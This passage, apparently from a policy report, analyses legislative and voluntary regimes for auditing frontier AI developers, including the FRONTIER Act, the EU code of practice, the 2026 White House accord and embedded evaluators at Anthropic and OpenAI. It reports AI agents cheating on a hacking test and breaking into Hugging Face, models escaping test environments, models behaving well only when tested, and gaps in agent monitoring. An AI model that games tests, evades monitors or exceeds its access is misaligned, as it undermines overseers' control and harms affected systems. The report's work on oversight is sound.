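The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't delay or suppress it. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to decide whether those plans were adequate. If the IVO later learned that an earlier favourable conclusion was no longer true, it would have to report this within seven days.

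If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days. After giving the company a chance to contest the suspension, the Secretary could issue a renewable 90-day order. As in the nuclear industry, a private reviewer's bad report could lead the government to order a shutdown.

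A developer that refused to hire an IVO or give it access could be fined up to $1 million a day. That is up to $365 million a year, or 1.8% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### How independent the verifiers would be

Under the bill, the developer would still choose its IVO. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could license only IVOs that had shown their independence from the AI industry. But an IVO that met those conditions could want to keep a large client.

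Two provisions would make leniency riskier for IVOs than it was for Gujarat's auditors. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce or check an IVO's findings, though such re-checks would not be routine, as re-measurement was in Gujarat.

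However, the bill would also protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But a careless IVO would face little risk of liability to victims, so nearly all the pressure to be thorough would have to come from the Under Secretary.

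The bill offers developers no such protection. A favourable assessment might still help a developer in court, but the developer would hire the IVO because the law required it.

### What Congress might do to state law

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Federal audits would therefore replace the Illinois ones.

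California's new laws on auditors might survive, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers and AB 1405 places its main duties on auditors. The bill would also leave states free to protect children from harmful uses of AI, so California's compulsory child-safety audits of companion chatbots have a good chance of surviving too. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules by requesting the reports and suing developers for penalties.

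On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. Illinois could then keep any audit requirement that went beyond the federal rules, and California could still decide to assign auditors to developers. As of 29 November, the sponsors had not released the full text.

Technology companies want Congress to set one standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That argument is weaker against frontier audits, which apply only to companies with very large budgets. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states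 need to respond to new risks as the technology changes, but he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### The prospects in Congress

In September the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

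In the Senate, a Republican objection on 29 September blocked Democratic Senator Mark Warner's bill to make safety reviews mandatory. Warner has promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, so a single objection doesn't show how many senators oppose it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were separately negotiating a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test developers' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Using government auditors would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses its own auditor, but the government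 would have to find enough qualified staff. The negotiators were also considering barring states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes new AI legislation more likely to reach a vote, but Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Developers can therefore expect more pressure from Congress, but they can't be confident that a law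 will follow.

### The European Union's code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed mandatory requirements on providers of general-purpose AI models, in areas such as transparency and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, which include risks to public safety.

The Act leaves much of the detail open, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs it accepts commitments more specific than the Act's and gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

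One of those commitments is to have qualified independent evaluators test the company's most advanced models. A signatory can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter because few organisations can do the work. Evaluators who test the model wouldn't necessarily examine whether staff follow the company's release procedures.

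In return, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, which should give them more predictability and less paperwork, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and can't be as sure in advance that the Commission will accept it. Cooperative tax programmes offer similar early certainty.

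### Fines under the AI Act

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Signing the code doesn't make a company immune. It still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. But signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The benefit is less precise than the penalty relief in Italy's tax programme. A developer can calculate the largest fine it could face in Europe but not how much signing the code would reduce it. (A later section considers how expected fines affect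 the decision to volunteer.)

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Kroet (2025). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. OpenAI saw the code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder. Google signed despite its concerns that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, delay approvals and expose trade secrets.

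Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, according to *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*. If he is right, a signatory accepts duties the law doesn't impose, in exchange for a benefit of uncertain size. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

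Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, whereas few exempt listed companies chose to buy an audit of their financial controls. One likely reason is that AI developers already had to comply with the Act, so signing mainly changed how they would demonstrate compliance. They also signed a year before the Commission could fine them, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement was enough to persuade many. But signing a code is easier than passing an audit, and some may have signed mainly to stay on good terms with European regulators.

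Meta's refusal is harder to explain by the size of the possible fine. The maximum depends on the whole company's turnover, so Meta's advertising revenue exposes it to a much larger fine than a smaller developer would face for the same violation. Meta may have expected to comply with the Act without signing the code, or doubted that the Commission would fine it heavily. The American government had already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and more such pressure could make large fines less likely.

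## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The European code helps companies meet legal duties they would have anyway. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not backed by any law, and the six companies that signed it got no regulatory benefit in return.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the European code a year earlier.

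### Four layers and their deadlines

The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The original text had no firm deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

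| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways | A plan by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
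| Independent external auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls are operating as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the other three groups, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | A first meeting by 31 January 2027, if possible |

Listed companies have the same four layers for their accounts. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the board committee responsible for hiring the auditor, while the accord does not specify who chooses.

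The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies before a model reaches customers. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed began when models reached the internet from test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, and a control that started at release would have missed them.

The third layer covers only operating effectiveness. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's monitoring system reviews one in every 1,000 sessions in which an AI agent works on its own, chosen at random. If agents tried to break into outside systems in ten sessions, the system would have only about a 1% chance of reviewing any of those ten, but it would still be operating as intended. An auditor could point out that the design is poor, but the accord doesn't require that judgement.

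Some deadlines also bind the companies more firmly than others. According to CNA, the White House said the companies "committed" to having minimum standards in place but "will aim" to hold the board committee meeting. The weakest commitment involves the board, which can overrule executives and so could do the most about a bad report.

No published deadline requires a finished audit. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and meet the deadline even if the work began the following summer. The auditor might also have little to test at first. By the same date, the companies have to announce only a roadmap and timetable for introducing technical controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

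The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. Setting auditing standards would be new work for the Forum, whose 2025 report on outside assessments excluded broader auditing. It is unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one set for all six companies or a separate set for each.

### The first outside reviewers

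OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says their assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic has an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, but presents it as carrying out an earlier pledge by Amodei, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*. Meta apparently had not named an auditor by early December.

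OpenAI's four groups all specialise in studying AI models. That is enough to qualify them under the accord, which allows an "auditor or evaluator". To satisfy the third layer, though, the evaluator has to assess the company's controls, not just test what a model can do.

### What the accord leaves out

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the accord's main omissions: it does not define an independent auditor or set rules for auditors' qualifications, their methods or the contents of their reports. Gujarat's auditors worked under rules on several of these matters, more than the signatories' auditors will start with, and still gave false reports to please the plants that paid them.

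The companies also don't have to publish the audits, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. From 2028, Illinois will require redacted audit reports, which will partly fill this gap. But those reports will cover the developer's own safety framework, which may not include every control in the accord.

No agency supervises the companies' compliance, and the accord has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Ordinary law might still apply to a company that lied about its audits, since American regulators can act against companies that deceive customers or investors. But a company that quietly did less than it had promised would be much harder to pursue.

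The accord also doesn't require the board committee to ensure that the company delays a release until it has fixed a serious problem that an auditor finds. The committee only has to ensure that the company fixes the problem. The accord could adopt Homewood and colleagues' proposal to agree in advance which failures would delay which actions.

Finally, the signatories get none of the regulatory benefits that other programmes offer, and their joint work on standards may create a new legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Protection from such lawsuits would be valuable, but Congress would have to provide it, because a voluntary accord can't change antitrust law.

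### An auditor's objection and the case for the accord

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but argues that two developers could both fulfil it with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. The other might agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers could mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

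She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. Like Homewood and colleagues, she would combine technical evaluators with assurance professionals. OpenAI's four groups offer mostly technical expertise.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so stricter qualifications would probably bring the company business. But the evidence from Gujarat supports the article's main point, and California has already accepted part of it by barring auditors from evaluating their own earlier work.

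*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a technology auditor, similarly argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. This is also a commercial interest, but the public shares it, as Gujarat's underpriced audits showed.

Some of the missing standards may come from work already under way for customers. Desai points to a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the certification organisation AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This suits a business that wants to know whether an agent is safe to use, but it wouldn't necessarily cover a developer's decisions about training or releasing a dangerous model.

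The signatories argue that the controls are worth having whether or not the law requires them. In a post on X, Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. He has also described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

The National Law Review makes a stronger argument, similar to the one for regulatory markets, that a requirement to have effective controls and let a qualified outsider test them might last longer than detailed technical rules. But this argument supports outside audits in general, so it applies equally to a law that made them compulsory and set rules for the auditors.

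The accord's main advantage over such a law is speed. If the companies keep to their deadlines, they will hire auditors at least a year before the Illinois requirement begins. In that time, auditors could learn which records they need and which controls they can't yet test, and legislators could use the results if the companies shared them.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023

Most of the signatories had made safety promises to the White House before. According to Crowell & Moring, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, but xAI did not. Among other things, the companies promised to have staff and outsiders test models before release and to protect the weights of unreleased models.

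The 2023 commitments did not assign any outside body to check whether companies kept them. They also focused on models more than on the organisations behind them, so a developer could have kept its promise to let outsiders test its models without letting any outsider examine its release approvals or incident handling. The accord goes further by committing the companies to an outside check of their internal controls.

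The earlier commitments also didn't spare the companies from state laws for long. Crowell & Moring attributes those laws partly to growing concern about more powerful models and the recent breaches by AI agents.

### Why companies signed without a reward

The companies have said publicly why they think the controls are important, but not why they chose to sign a joint agreement with the President, so any account of their motives is partly inference.

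Public pressure after the summer's incidents is one likely reason the companies signed the accord. Its promise to keep models from hacking other systems closely matches what had gone wrong, which is good evidence that the incidents influenced the text. But of the six signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made the disclosures that Infosecurity Magazine connects with the accord. The other three may have worried that their competitors' failures would damage them too, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Unlike the chemical industry's original Responsible Care code, the accord includes an outside check, although a company could satisfy it with a weak audit.

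The companies may also have hoped to avoid legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law. On the day the companies signed it, a Republican senator blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that the accord led the senator to block the bill or that the companies signed to prevent it.

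Some companies may have wanted to influence a future law more than to prevent one. Technology companies have asked Congress for a single national standard, and Crowell & Moring finds many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress copied the accord closely, developers could still choose their own auditors and keep the reports private. This motive is speculative, but it would explain why companies that want a federal law would also sign a voluntary agreement.

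If the threat of legislation was the main reason, the companies may do less once it recedes, as Short and Toffel's research on self-policing suggests. Continued monitoring could help prevent that, but so far it has consisted mainly of the task force's meeting in December. The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline. It could say in that report which companies had met their deadlines.

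Another possible motive is to make competitors meet the same requirements. A developer that lets an auditor delay a launch may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may be more willing to accept an audit if the others do. The agreement to set standards together is some evidence for this. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord doesn't let the companies inspect one another, as operators of American nuclear plants do, or read one another's audits, so a company that paid for a demanding audit couldn't easily tell whether its competitors had chosen less demanding ones. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have made no promises under the accord.

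Signing may also have required little of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which goes further than the accord. From 2028, the Illinois law will require any signatory it covers to have an annual audit anyway. In return for signing, the companies could hope for goodwill from an administration whose decisions affect their business. Nvidia, for example, needs federal permission to export its most advanced chips to China. There is no direct evidence that the hope of goodwill persuaded any of them, but it would help explain why Nvidia joined an agreement written mainly for developers of AI models.

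## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The White House accord commits its signatories to an outside assessment but does not specify how much the assessor may see. Two signatories had already promised more access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators work inside the developer, use its internal systems and talk to its staff. No law set the terms of the companies' agreements with evaluators, so those terms show which parts of outside review the companies readily accept and which they resist.

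### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, considers that too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
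- Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
- A model may recognise a test and behave well during it.

The summer's worst incident illustrates the first reason. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

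Embedded evaluators could also help a developer support a claim without publishing its secrets. Suppose a developer says that its training never rewarded a model for deceiving people. Outsiders would need the training records to check this, but publishing them would help competitors copy the method. Apollo Research proposes that an evaluator read the records and report only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider can, but it thinks evaluators could specialise in detecting scheming (AI models covertly working against their developers) and apply that expertise at several companies. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in making this case.

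Better access doesn't solve the scientific problems of testing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. An embedded evaluator may therefore reach firmer conclusions about the company's controls than about how its models will behave.

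### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work at the company. The six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied mostly on written answers and interviews.

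METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their technical design). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share it when an assessment requires it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The exclusion of privileged information could matter most after an incident, because companies often have lawyers lead the investigation. That can make some of the records privileged, and METR might then have to reconstruct events from logs and interviews.

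Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For example, if METR found that a safety test had used too little computing power and Anthropic had the amount removed, METR could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that the missing figure was important.

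Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to use what it learns at one developer at another. One of Apollo's arguments for using outsiders was that they can carry lessons between developers.

METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, so it has no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic, though it could lose its access. Individual donors, foundations and public bodies fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

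There is some evidence that a developer will keep working with an evaluator that criticizes it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

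### SecureBio and Accenture

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The highest level adds employee-like access.

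SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic says it needs to approve new evaluators' reports only temporarily, while the evaluators learn how its models work. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a level has a reason to soften its first report.

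Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

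Anthropic announced that it will pay Accenture directly, though it said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

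Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to meet the second condition, but a report that damaged Anthropic's reputation could also hurt the two companies' joint business. By contrast, US law limits the other business financial auditors can do with companies they audit.

### OpenAI's summer trial

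OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation on a small scale before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. Reuters reports that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

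The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose independently what it had redacted. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, because describing a weakness could help someone exploit it. But readers need to know when a company has removed something, or they can't judge how complete the summary is. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

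The trial also lasted only 16 working days, so two researchers could contribute at most 32 days of work between them. That was enough to find faults in OpenAI's monitoring, but probably not to show that there were no others.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
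- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after the main training.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. It will also publish some of what it learns.

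Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares the role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Apollo's assignment is more like an audit, because it will test four specific claims. The claims are that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that demanding tests can't provoke them into trying, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended checking developers' stated claims, which gives the evaluator criteria that most reviews of AI developers lack.

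But none of the four claims covers the company's release procedures. METR's proposed second assessment would examine an internal control more directly, by looking at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI described the agreement for this assessment as preliminary.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

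Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring tool for a weekend. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report what happened, subject to redaction. If it can't see those logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant. There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, since a single employee can be mistaken. A financial auditor wouldn't rely on one person's word either, but can refuse to give an opinion if the company withholds the records.

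OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the pilot. The researchers in the summer trial had no right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

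### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

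OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

The critics are right that these terms fall short of an employee's access. The lack of standards may explain why OpenAI began cautiously, but Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier despite the same lack. OpenAI's agreements do have the advantages of bringing in four groups with different skills and letting METR study a major training run in detail. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them, but agrees that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

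| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, but no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and documents, depending on the assessment, but no internal Slack |
| Staff interviews | Employees may talk to METR as to a colleague, except about the excluded subjects | Apollo may talk to approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
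| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | The groups can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, and Apollo needs confirmation or independent proof of what employees tell it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence, though Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Funding | METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no money from AI companies, and OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests |

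The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Both companies' terms largely provide that openness. OpenAI's list of approved employees makes private interviews difficult for Apollo, because the employees with the most awkward information may not be on it.

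Results from inside the companies will take time. Apollo plans two reports, and its four months will end in mid-March 2027 if its team started on the day of the announcement. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### The dispute over publication

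Anthropic's terms came out of difficult negotiations. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic seemed more flexible, according to one of them.

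Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but it had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

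The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. One proposed safeguard was to have company employees watch the evaluators, which would make private interviews impossible. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Since few groups can do this work, that restriction would leave some developers without a qualified evaluator or force each group to hire separate teams.

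Some of the disagreement is hard to avoid, because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model can help competitors estimate what the model cost and help the public judge how capable it might be. A contract can narrow such disputes by listing the protected categories in advance, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, but someone still has to decide whether a particular sentence fits one of them.

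More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter saying that evaluators should, at a minimum, control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, the signatories also opposed embedding evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that condition. If every qualified group insisted on these terms, a developer couldn't find a more lenient evaluator. But the letter isn't binding, and a developer can turn to a consulting firm instead.

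Evaluators may also censor themselves to keep their access. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. They planned two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and the evaluators revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

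The two groups stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

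Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three dismissed researchers with any specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

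OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also promised to continue with embedded assessors.

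Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, all three had publicly expressed alarm about AI, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. This shows that OpenAI had tolerated some public criticism, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI later dismissed him. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. The November agreement shows that it didn't, although critics found the terms too narrow.

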